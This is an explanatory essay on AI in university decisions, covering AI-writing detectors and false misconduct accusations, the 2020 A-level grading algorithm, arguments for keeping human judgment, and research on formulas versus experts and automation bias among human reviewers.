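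Better engineering may never eliminate false accusations. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, bases this claim on total variation distance (D), a measure of how much two distributions differ. Here, one distribution covers the essays a particular student might write, and the other covers those an AI system might write. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any detector that sees only the text, the detection rate minus that student's false-positive rate can't exceed D. If D is 0.7 for a student who writes rather like AI, a detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 10% of that student's essays.

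The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show how many students have a D that low. The error rates on older essays suggest that few students did before ChatGPT. There may be more now if students who read AI text every day begin to write like it.

### Universities that switched detectors off

Australian Catholic University's guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, described Turnitin's detector as an initial flag that staff should not use as the only evidence for an allegation. But internal documents indicated that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone, according to *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), an investigation for the Australian broadcaster ABC.

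The documents recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any that relied only on the detector. Most of these students therefore never had a finding against them, but an accusation alone can do harm. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she waited, and she believes this was partly why she missed out on a graduate job.

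The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, the other 600 could have led to at most about 600 breaches. ACU also said that about half of its confirmed breaches involved AI, so the total could be at most about 1,200, or a fifth of referrals. Yet the university said it dismissed only a quarter of referrals. Either the 90% figure is too high or many AI referrals ended in some other way, perhaps as a minor breach or a finding about something else. The reports therefore can't establish how many students ACU wrongly accused.

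ACU began a trial without the detector on March 17, 2025, according to its *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025). Curtin University, also in Australia, disabled the detector on all campuses from January 1, 2026. Curtin's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) gives trust, clarity and better assessment as the reasons, and doesn't mention errors. Both universities kept Turnitin's text matching. Aformeziem, in *Catching the wrong students*, reports that the University of Waterloo stopped using the detector in September 2025, and that UCLA and UC San Diego stopped in 2024.

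Staff can still suspect students of using AI after a university switches off its detector. ACU's guidance lists an absence of typing errors as a possible sign of AI, but a careful student with a spell checker would leave none either. Made-up references are much better evidence because anyone can check whether a reference exists.

### The case for keeping a detector

The University of Melbourne lets staff use Turnitin's detector but does not allow an allegation based on the score alone. The university's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* cites the company's 2023 tests, in which the detector caught 84.2% of AI-written documents and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 800,000 older papers. In the example of 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, it would flag 84 correctly and about 6 wrongly, so 93% of its flags would be correct. The test figures are Turnitin's own and predate current language models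 and humanizers.

The best argument for keeping a detector is that lecturers are poor at spotting AI writing without one. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) cites a study in which experienced teachers identified only 38% of AI texts, and another in which markers at a British university missed 94% of AI submissions. In the admissions study, if GPTZero's labels are taken as correct, staff shown one human-written essay and one AI-written essay would have picked out the AI one about 70% of the time. A university that drops its detector but still polices take-home essays for AI use may be relying on staff judgement that is less accurate than the detector.

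Sydney draws the opposite conclusion from the same research. It has never given staff a detector, and it now lets students use AI in all unsupervised assignments if they acknowledge it. It uses supervised assessments to check what students have learned. This removes most of the need to detect AI, but Aformeziem concedes that oral examinations and staged submissions take more staff time per student.

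A detector can also make human judgment worse. Sydney warns of confirmation bias, in which a lecturer who has seen a flag looks for tidy grammar and stock phrases to support it. The detector may have responded to those same features, in which case the lecturer has counted one piece of evidence twice. Melbourne's list of further evidence has this weakness because it includes language untypical of the subject or level. The list also includes false references and file metadata, which are more independent of the detector's score. Drafts can help too, although Sydney points out that AI can now produce convincing ones and that a student who kept none may be innocent.

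Melbourne's system also does not show students the detector's percentage or its highlighted report. The OIA wants universities to share such reports because students can't contest a report they haven't seen. It has no authority in Australia, but the same reasoning applies there.

Proper investigation takes time that markers may not have. A Melbourne tutor quoted in *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in the student magazine Farrago, said the university pays for 30 minutes per essay, while a thorough check for AI takes about two hours. At that rate, the 98 flags in the original example would need 196 hours of investigation on top of 500 hours of marking. One student told the magazine that the university formally accused her four months after she submitted her essay. Her hearing lasted about five minutes, and she was asked only why her writing might have come up as AI-generated. The university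 dropped the allegation the following week.

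## Why institutions keep judgment human

People made all the flawed misconduct findings that the OIA criticized, so a university needs a reason beyond AI's mistakes to prefer human judgment. Seven arguments recur in university policies and in writing on law and philosophy. They concern accountability, contestability, individual judgment, respect, the mission of a university, religious belief, and legitimacy.

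Some of these arguments are contingent: they depend on faults that AI systems might lose or attitudes that people might change. Others are permanent, because they would hold even if a system made fewer errors than any person. A policy that AI may never make a decision needs a permanent reason, since a contingent one justifies the ban only while the fault or attitude remains.

### Accountability

When a university's decision can seriously harm someone, somebody must answer for it by explaining it, correcting it if it is wrong, and facing consequences if it was careless. Software can't do this, since a marking system can't lose a job or a reputation for wrongly failing a student. To conclude from this that a person must make the decision, one must also assume that only the decision-maker can answer for it.

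Being accountable for a decision does not seem to require reviewing it personally. A university president is accountable for thousands of decisions she has never seen, and a dean who approves an automated process is accountable for its results.

Defenders of the premise can reply that the dean can say why the school bought the system, how often it makes mistakes and who checks it, but not why Ines Duarte is on the waiting list. He can tell her only that a generally reliable system put her there, while an officer who had read her file could tell her what counted against her. The University of Jamestown's undated *UJ AI Governance and Framework* requires an explanation like the officer's when AI assists with hiring or performance evaluation. Staff must keep review notes and give a "clear human rationale".

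The reply works only for decisions that involve discretion. If a fixed formula sets a financial aid award, the dean can fully explain a refusal by citing the formula and the family's income. Accountability therefore requires a person to make the individual decision only if the explanation has to include a judgment about the person affected. It always requires a named person with real control over the system, since naming someone without control only gives the university somebody to blame.

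### Contestability

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to contest important decisions that now involve AI, such as university admissions. They model this right on due process, the legal guarantee of a fair procedure. They observe that American proposals have focused on regulating AI systems in advance and as a whole.

The right to contest a decision supports requiring a human decision-maker only if two further premises hold. The first is that a challenge is worth making only if the decision depends on the stated reasons, so that refuting them would overturn it. The second is that AI systems can't provide reasons their decisions depend on, since a language model may write an equally fluent explanation for a different mark.

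Having a person sign the explanation doesn't solve this. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a Nevada plan to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would analyze the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee who agreed would sign the decision. If she disagreed, she would revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The claimant would receive reasons signed by a person, but five minutes is too short for that person to have worked through a transcript. The referee would also have an incentive to sign, because only disagreement leads to an investigation. A university runs a similar risk if a language model drafts the outcome letter in a misconduct case, because the letter may give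 reasons that the panel never considered.

Huq doubts that people explain their decisions much better than machines do. He argues that the criminal justice system is as opaque to an ordinary defendant as an algorithm is, and that officials make many decisions without giving reasons. In his view, machine decisions do have reasons, which designers supply earlier when they choose the training data and the features the system considers. Officials can't easily change those reasons afterwards to suit a result they want.

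However, designers give reasons for general rules. Those reasons might explain why an admissions model counts failed courses, but not why it counted Ines's algebra grade after she had passed the course. If an officer tells her that the algebra grade was the reason, she can send him the transcript. He must then change the decision or give another reason, which she can also contest. How accurately he described his original thinking matters less once he has committed to a reason she can test.

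Huq discusses a real case taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq argues that we should ask whether the system as a whole was flawed, not whether it was wrong about Taylor. He does not object to audits, but he argues that individual reviews cost money that could be spent improving the system for everyone, and that reviewers may add errors of their own.

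This is a good argument against having staff decide every case again, but a weaker one against listening to people like Taylor, who can supply information the system lacks. A university that refuses to look at Ines's transcript gains very little accuracy in other cases.

But software, rather than a person, could read the transcript, correct the grade and recalculate the result. A student's claim that her essay's argument is better than the marker thought is harder to handle. A language model can respond to such a claim, but a university would have to show that the model changes marks in response to good arguments and not bad ones.

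### Individual judgment and the A-level grades of 2020

A third argument is based on individual justice, the idea that each person deserves a decision on the merits of her own case. A rule fitted to a group misses details particular to her, so someone who can see those details should decide. This argument came up in England in 2020, when the exam regulator used a statistical model to moderate grades for a whole year of school leavers.

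A levels are the exams that many English students take at 18, and universities usually make offers that depend on the grades. In March 2020, the government canceled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to give each student the grade she would most likely have achieved, and to rank the students in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Some schools were more generous than others, which was unfair to students at stricter schools.

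Ofqual therefore adjusted the grades with a statistical model called Direct Centre Performance ("centre" means a school or college). For each subject at each school, the model started with previous years' grades and allowed for any difference between those students' earlier exam results and those of this year's students. Students then received the predicted grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

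Suppose 20 students at a school took physics and the model predicted two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The student ranked first would get an A, even if she was the best physicist the school had ever taught and her teacher had given her an A*. The student ranked ninth would get a C, however close she was to the student ranked eighth. But if a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both the current entry and the past data, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, so a student in a tiny class was more likely to keep a generous grade.

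Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported that the model lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades and raised 2.26%. The adjustment reduced the share of A and A* grades from 37.7% to 27.6%. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a student who needed an A for her university place could still have lost it by getting a B.

Reports differed on whether the 2020 A-level adjustments lowered poorer students' grades more than those of better-off students. Carr (2020), in *A level results 2020*, reported that they did. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) describes the adjustments as similar across groups overall, but reports larger reductions for students of higher socioeconomic status at A and A*, and the reverse at lower grades. Both accounts can be correct, because the result depends on which grades are compared.

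The government and Ofqual soon gave way. Under a decision announced on August 17, students received the higher of their teacher's grade and their calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* says this was because calculated grades "did not command public confidence".

Ofqual had tested the model on the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it put more than 90% of students within one grade of their actual result, which Ofqual considered broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. Teachers had not ranked the 2019 students, so the test couldn't measure how much harm a bad ranking would do. But people had objected to more than the error rate. Correspondence published by Schools Week (2021) contains a warning, written before the results, that students would be judged on "their schools' prior attainment and not on individual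 merit". The physicist in the example lost her A* because of how other people had done in earlier years, not because of her own performance in an exam.

This strongly supports judging students on their own work, but gives less support to having a person do the judging. As Huq notes, a machine can use evidence about the individual, and a person can rely on statistics. An official who lowered the physicist's grade by hand because of her school's record would have wronged her in the same way, while a program that marked her exam paper would not. The 2020 process also relied on human judgment, since the teachers' rankings determined which student got which grade.

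Huq sees no obvious objection to using group evidence when the decision is a prediction, since governments rely on it for rules about seat belts and vaccines. Ofqual in effect turned a grade into a prediction of how a student would have done, but people expect a grade to certify what the student has done. A degree mark also certifies what a student has done. Admissions decisions are partly predictions, so the case for using group evidence is stronger there.

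One argument for human judgment is that designers must choose in advance what evidence a model will use, while a person can notice something nobody planned for, such as a year a student spent nursing her mother. Ofqual tried to identify students for whom its 2020 grading model might be unreliable, but concluded in *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) that appeals after the results were essential so that more evidence could be considered. Language models have since weakened this argument because they can read a student's whole file, including a letter about her mother.

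After reading a student's letter, someone still has to decide how much a year of caring for a parent should offset a failed algebra course. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and they criticize the common claim that human judgment is so flawed that machines are bound to improve on it. If they are right, a study of how well a model predicts grades leaves out part of what a good decision requires.

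### Respect and role-reversible judgment

Suppose software could decide misconduct cases more accurately than any panel. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that some judgments should remain with people even then. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts her neighbor knows she could one day be the defendant, with the neighbor on the jury. They see judgment between people who could change places as a form of self-rule. On this view, AI systems shouldn't be judges until they can also be defendants.

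Some university decisions are made by people who could later face the same process themselves. A student who sits on a disciplinary panel could face an accusation next term, and a professor who votes on a colleague's promotion may be a candidate herself in two years. This is less true of marking and admissions, because a lecturer will never again hand in a first-year essay and an admissions officer is unlikely to apply for a place. An argument that they were once students and applicants would rest on their memory of the process rather than on their still being subject to it.

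In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that human judges should be subject to the judgments they impose, but questions whether AI judges need to be. On this view, role-reversibility matters because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For instance, the prospect of changing places may discourage a panel from imposing penalties its members would think outrageous if they received them. Software with no interests of its own may not need that restraint.

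In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. For example, a panel that finds a student copied a page in the week of her father's funeral could give her a warning, although the usual penalty is a mark of zero. A university could also program a system to reduce penalties after a bereavement, but the rules would then entitle the student to the lower penalty, so granting it would not be mercy.

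Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* contains two replies. The first is that mercy is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it, which makes it a poor basis for a right. The second is that a human decision may be less dignified than an automated one. A person may have her faults aired in front of a hurried, powerful official who doesn't know her and may simply dislike her. A student who needs an extension after a miscarriage might much rather have software check a doctor's note than talk to three professors.

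Students have no right to mercy, but a university can still have good reasons to offer it, just as it can with scholarships. A university that values mercy should make sure that someone can relent before a severe penalty takes effect. It doesn't need a person to decide every case, because students who are cleared don't need mercy.

Huq's point about dignity is harder to answer. It suggests that respect sometimes means letting the student choose between software and a person, at least where the software only checks whether she meets a condition. If she chooses the software and it refuses her, she should still be able to go to a person.

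Huq's doubts are also limited to decisions that governments make in large numbers and with enough past data to make good predictions. He says this excludes many of the matters that courts now settle by trial. He also accepts that someone might reasonably complain if an algorithm decided a question of moral reasoning. Screening 10,000 applications falls within these limits, but a misconduct hearing looks much more like a trial, because a panel has to establish what one student did and how blameworthy it was. However, Huq wrote in 2020, when few people expected software to read a case file and discuss it.

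Critics of a right to a human decision disagree about what should replace it. Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has neither secured accurate decisions nor protected dignity, and wants the law to foster human agency in other ways, either alongside people in the loop or instead of them. In admissions, this might mean letting Ines check and correct the grades the software extracted before a person or machine assesses her, which would have helped her more than the officer's signature did.

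### The mission of a university

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished judgment from calculation. Calculation applies rules to given quantities to get a result, while judgment draws on values and the experience of living a human life. Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do some things, even if they can. In marking, adding up the points is calculation, and deciding whether a bold but flawed argument deserves a higher mark than a safe one is judgment.

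One argument for keeping judgment human is based on the university's mission, which is to form judgment in students and to exercise it in teaching and research. People acquire and keep judgment only by using it, so a university that hands its judgments to software weakens the ability it exists to develop.

Faculty bodies have adopted versions of this argument. Stony Brook University's *Statement of Principles Guiding Informed and Responsible Adoption and Use*, which its University Senate adopted on May 4, 2026, says AI-generated content should "augment without replacing human judgment", especially when the stakes are high. Under the statement, faculty must ensure that AI doesn't undermine expertise in their disciplines and that human mentors guide students. Nobody may present AI output as expert knowledge unless a qualified person has verified it and is accountable for it. The university's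 test of AI summaries in admissions could comply with these principles, as long as reviewers still read the letters themselves.

The Stony Brook statement also calls for consultation with the faculty union on working conditions and would let faculty decline particular AI tools. It cites a 2025 report on AI and the academic professions by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), the main professional association for American faculty. Professors have an obvious interest in concluding that software shouldn't do their jobs, which is a reason to examine their argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

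A more serious objection is that much of the judging in a university does little for its mission. A lecturer who spends fifteen minutes marking each of 300 essays might do more for her students' judgment by using those 75 hours to discuss their drafts with them. Universities have also let machines score multiple-choice exams for decades without losing their purpose.

Multiple-choice exams are a weak precedent, because faculty write the questions and decide which answers are correct, and the machine only counts. The 75 hours are harder to dismiss. The best reply is that a lecturer who stops marking will gradually lose the sense of standards she needs to check the software, and new lecturers will never acquire it. But she can keep her sense of standards by marking 60 of the 300 essays. The mission argument therefore supports a rule that software should never do all of the marking, but not a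 ban on its doing any. It also has little bearing on decisions such as financial aid, because making them isn't the purpose of a university.

### Religious grounds

Some universities require human judgment because of their view of the person being judged. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) of Andrews University, a Seventh-day Adventist university in Michigan, has been in force since July 1, 2025. It affirms the dignity of every person as created in the image of God, citing Genesis 1:27, and states that "no university decision may be made by AI alone". A one-page version, *Generative AI Policy* (2025), puts Bible references beside each rule. For human oversight, it lists Genesis 1:27, James 1:5 and Proverbs 10:9. The full policy cites James 1:5 for the belief that true wisdom comes from God and Proverbs 10:9 for integrity.

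The University of Jamestown allows AI to assist with grading, research ethics review and performance appraisal, but says it "may never substitute for human judgment" in them. The university explains that each person deserves an evaluation "grounded in dignity, discernment, and moral responsibility", and that an employee is a valued member of God's creation, not a data point.

The argument behind these policies is that God gave every person dignity, that judging a being with dignity requires moral discernment, and that software has none. A believer could accept the first two premises and still question how much they require. Andrews also cites Genesis 1:27 beside its rule on data security, so the verse evidently supports careful treatment of people in general. Requiring a human decision in every case needs a further argument. It isn't obvious that a hurried examiner who gives a student the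 wrong mark honors her dignity more than an accurate program would.

Jamestown would presumably reply that the examiner can at least treat her with dignity, and that the university should make sure he does. Its framework holds evaluators personally accountable and requires them to document any help from AI. A private religious university can base a policy on such grounds because its staff and students have chosen to join it. A public university needs reasons that people of any faith or none could accept, and the argument from role-reversible judgment is the nearest secular equivalent.

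### What students will accept

The last argument for keeping decisions human is that students and applicants accept them more readily than automated ones. This matters for legitimacy because decisions work better, and a university governs more fairly, when the people affected accept how it makes them. The evidence for the claim about students is thin. The Wonkhe comment piece and the Instructure poll both suggest that students are wary of AI grading, but neither shows how students respond to a grading system they have used.

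*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomized trial with students from an introductory computing course for non-majors at a large public university in the United States. The students explained in plain English what short pieces of code did, and a grader built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, marked each explanation and gave feedback.

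The researchers told the 74 students in the control group only that an AI system would grade them. The 81 students in the treatment group also read a statement about how the grader worked and took a quiz on it. With each question, they saw how accurate the grader had been on past students' answers and how many answers the researchers had tested. Afterwards, everyone rated a series of statements from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree).

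| Statement | Average with transparency | Average without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| The feedback was helpful | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| I would like this grader to help me prepare for exams | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| I would like this grader to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| I would rather wait a week for human feedback | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.98 |

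Transparency made students think the grader was more accurate, but it did not make them more willing to let it grade their exams. Even the effect on perceived accuracy is uncertain, because the researchers compared the groups on nine statements. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if transparency had no effect. If the nine comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time.

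More surprisingly, both groups were fairly willing to have AI grade their exams. On average, they were neutral about waiting a week for a person to do it, although the researchers describe them as preferring the instant feedback. These students had reasons to be relaxed, since the exercise earned them only a little extra credit and they were used to automated grading in a course where staff checked the results in exams and heard appeals. Some still wrote that a person should verify any grade that counted. Orgill and colleagues also cite an earlier study of mathematical proofs, a more demanding task, in which an AI grader helped students score 11% higher but only about half of them were satisfied with it. Students may accept AI grading because they know that a person oversees it. If so, their acceptance is not a reason to remove that person.

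Transparency can also mislead students, who will probably think the accuracy figure they see on the screen is more precise than it is. The researchers aimed to test the grader on at least 20 past answers to each question and to keep its accuracy above 80%. But a grader that got 16 out of 20 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

The public reaction to the A-level grades doesn't show how far people objected to the algorithm and how far to the lower grades. People rejected the algorithm and accepted teachers' grades in its place, which seems to be better evidence for the legitimacy argument, but the switch lowered no student's grade and raised many. An algorithm that had raised 39% of grades instead of lowering them might have met much less resistance.

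Even a strong preference for human decisions might not last. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, suggests that the public may in time call for governments to let AI decide. Huq thinks that what strikes people as dehumanizing today may seem sensible to their children. But a university has to govern the students it has now, which is a good reason to keep decisions human this year and ask students again in a few years.

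### Which reasons would survive a better system

Most of the arguments for keeping judgment human would still hold even if an AI system marked essays more accurately than any examiner. But several of them would no longer hold if AI improved in some other way or if attitudes changed.

| Argument | Does greater accuracy defeat it? | What would remove the need for a person to decide each case? |
|---|---|---|
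| Accountability | No | A person who controls the system and can explain its individual decisions |
| Contestability | No | Stated reasons that really govern the result, and a system that changes its decision for good arguments only |
| Individual judgment | Mostly, if the accuracy comes from evidence about the individual | The same, plus a sound way to weigh moral considerations |
| Respect | No | Nothing in the system itself, unless it could be judged in the same way |
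| Mission | No | Nothing, but people need to decide only enough cases to keep their judgment |
| Religious dignity | No | Nothing, for those who hold that only a person can judge with discernment |
| Legitimacy | No, while people still object | A change in attitudes |

Contestability is a contingent reason to keep human markers, though it is the easiest reason to misclassify. A system could give better marks than any examiner and still produce explanations unrelated to how it reached those marks. That would give a university good reason to keep a human marker long after the software had become more accurate, but engineers might one day solve the problem.

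Only the arguments from respect, mission and religious dignity can justify never removing human judgment, and each covers only some decisions or people. The argument from respect is strongest for discipline and promotion, where the judges could face the same process, and for severe penalties, where mercy matters. The argument from mission covers academic work and requires people to practice judgment regularly, but not in every case. The religious argument applies more widely but binds only those who share the belief. None of the three gives a public university a permanent reason to have a person confirm the result of a financial aid formula.

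The permanent arguments also imply that the person must do more than most policies require. If a student is owed the judgment of someone who could be in her position, a lecturer who clicks "Confirm" without reading her essay hasn't given her that judgment. A rule against decisions "by AI alone", like the one at Andrews, allows this even though it conflicts with the belief behind the rule.

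## Objections to the requirement, and the evidence

Critics of human-in-the-loop requirements doubt that human judgment adds in practice what its supporters say it can. They object that people weigh evidence less consistently than formulas do, that reviewers miss the machine's errors, that the requirement gives false comfort and puts blame on the wrong person, and that review takes more time than it is worth.

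### Experts against formulas

The first objection long predates today's AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction. Grove and Meehl (1996) define both in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, people think about the information informally and perhaps discuss it with colleagues, while in the mechanical method they put it through a formal procedure such as an equation. An admissions officer who reads a file and forms an overall impression uses the clinical method. A university that adds each applicant's grade average to her test score and admits everyone above a cutoff uses the mechanical method.

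Meehl found that formulas usually did at least as well as experts, and later reviews found the same. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of health and behavior and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) is the review closest to university decisions. It covers 25 samples of students and workers from 17 studies. In each sample, experts and a formula predicted the same outcome from much the same information, though where the information differed, the experts usually had more. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 0 for a useless prediction and 1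 for a perfect one. The last column roughly estimates how often each method would rank two randomly chosen people correctly, assuming that predictions and outcomes follow bell curves.

| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Experts | Pairs in the right order (formula, experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 70%, 66% |
| Other academic results, such as finishing a degree | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 66%, 65% |
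| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 65%, 59% |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 64%, 62% |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 60%, 55% |

The formulas' advantage is largest for jobs. For grades, it is about four more correct comparisons in every hundred. A formula also tends to predict less accurately for new people than for the group whose data produced it. When Kuncel and colleagues allowed for this as strictly as they could, the advantage disappeared for advancement and for academic results other than grades, although the experts didn't predict any outcome better than the formulas did.

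The academic evidence is old and limited. All of those studies date from 1943 to 1972, and the analysis of grades covers fewer than 500 students for each method. Results also vary widely between studies. In a 1971 study of graduate admissions, a formula's correlation with later success was 0.40 and the admissions committee's was 0.19, but the committee's figure came from only 23 students. In a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, the correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula.

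Experts do worse than formulas mainly because they are inconsistent. An admissions officer may give great weight to test scores in one file and to the essay in the next, without a good reason for the change. Kuncel and colleagues cite earlier research finding that a formula built from an expert's own past judgments tends to predict better than the expert. The formula does better because it always applies the expert's usual weights, and her departures from them are usually mistakes.

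GRADE, the Texas admissions model, may have predicted students' success better than the committee it imitated, even if it learned some of the committee's prejudice. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### What the comparison leaves out

The studies compare ways of combining information, but people seem to be good at collecting it. Someone has to interview an applicant or judge her essay before a formula has a number to use. Kuncel and colleagues therefore want experts to gather information about candidates and leave the combining to a formula.

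University policies tend to let AI extract grades and summarize letters, then require a person to combine the results into a final decision. If the research is right, this gives people the step they do worst and AI the step people do best. An admissions office that had staff read and rate every letter, then let a published formula choose among the applicants, would break many of these policies. But it would probably serve Ines Duarte better than the officer who agreed with an on-screen suggestion, because someone would have read about the year she spent nursing her mother.

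Meehl himself described when an expert should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight, but the expert knows he has just broken his leg, the expert should ignore the formula. But experts think they have found such exceptions too often. According to the research that Kuncel and colleagues cite, experts' insights add little or no accuracy to a formula on average.

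Ines's missing algebra grade is different from a broken leg, because the formula had the wrong data. No choice of weights could have corrected that. An officer who noticed the error could enter the right grade and run the formula again, without relying on her intuition about what the grade meant.

The objection also applies only to predictions, such as those in admissions and hiring, because researchers can check later whether the expert or the formula was right. Marks and misconduct findings are about past work and conduct, so no later outcome could show that a formula judges an essay better than the lecturer who read it.

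A language model is also not a formula in Meehl's sense, because its standards can change when the supplier updates it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models score 2,377 essays from two public collections. On a Brazilian exam scored from 0 to 1,000, the models differed in severity by as much as 219 points. Severity shifted in all five comparisons between versions of a model, by as much as 133 points. After an adjustment for how widely each group spread its scores, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as among trained human raters.

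Averaging at most two scores from the same model gave a stable result, but not one as accurate as a human's. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* describes another study whose models gave an essay much the same mark each time but were "inadequate predictors" of the human mark. A university that keeps one version of a model for a whole exam can therefore get marks as consistent as a formula's. But if the supplier changes the version between the spring and autumn exams, the two groups of students may face different standards without anyone at the university having decided that they should.

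### Reviewers who see a wrong score

Even if people should make the final decision, they may not make it well after seeing a machine's answer. Automation bias can make a reviewer accept a wrong output, or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. For example, an officer may not look for a missing page because the software has labeled the file complete.

Anchoring can happen even when people don't trust the number. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65, though they had no reason to think the wheel's number was related to the answer. Telling lecturers that a marking model is unreliable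 may therefore reduce automation bias and still leave their marks too close to the model's.

In the most relevant recent experiment, Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos asked more than 1,300 teachers in Greece to grade student work that came with a deliberately wrong score (Monash University, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*). The researchers randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether teachers were told it came from an AI system or a human colleague. They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from an objective rating of the work.

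When the score was too harsh, the teachers' marks ended up 22% further from the objective rating if they believed the score came from AI rather than a colleague. For example, a mark that was 10 points too low when they thought a colleague had produced the score would have been about 12 points too low when they thought AI had. When the score was too lenient, its supposed source made no detectable difference.

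The 22% compares two groups who both saw a wrong score, so it measures the effect of the AI label, not the share of AI errors that teachers missed. Measuring the effect of the score itself would require a third group who graded the work without seeing any score. Still, the result is worrying for a student whom a model has marked too low, because her lecturer may correct the model's score less than a colleague's.

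Megalokonomou told PsyPost that the study tests the standard reassurance that a human will check the AI's work. EducationHQ reports that the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate degrees or said they were confident with technology. Universities often choose such people to try out new software, so a pilot may find fewer problems than a trial with ordinary staff would. The researchers are developing a training program. A 2026 trial registered as *Teacher Biases and AI* may provide separate evidence on training by comparing the grades given by teachers without AI, with AI but no training, and with both AI and training.

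Experience with the task appears to help people resist wrong suggestions, but not enough to prevent many errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after showing them suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%. A new teaching assistant checking a model's marks is in much the same position as the inexperienced radiologists.

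The broadest evidence on people working with AI is now somewhat dated. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and to do worse than it when the AI outperformed people. A likely reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

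If that pattern still holds, a human reviewer is more likely to improve marks on essays, which models still mark poorly, than predictions of who will pass first-year chemistry. The pattern also suggests that review will help with fewer tasks as models get better, even if reviewers get no worse.

Defenders of review can reply that people and machines make different mistakes. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question in a Princeton computer science course. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a language model, o3-mini, each graded every answer. On solution quality, the two assistants gave the same grade in 87% of cases. The model matched the graduate assistant's grade in 67% of cases and the undergraduate assistant's in 63%.

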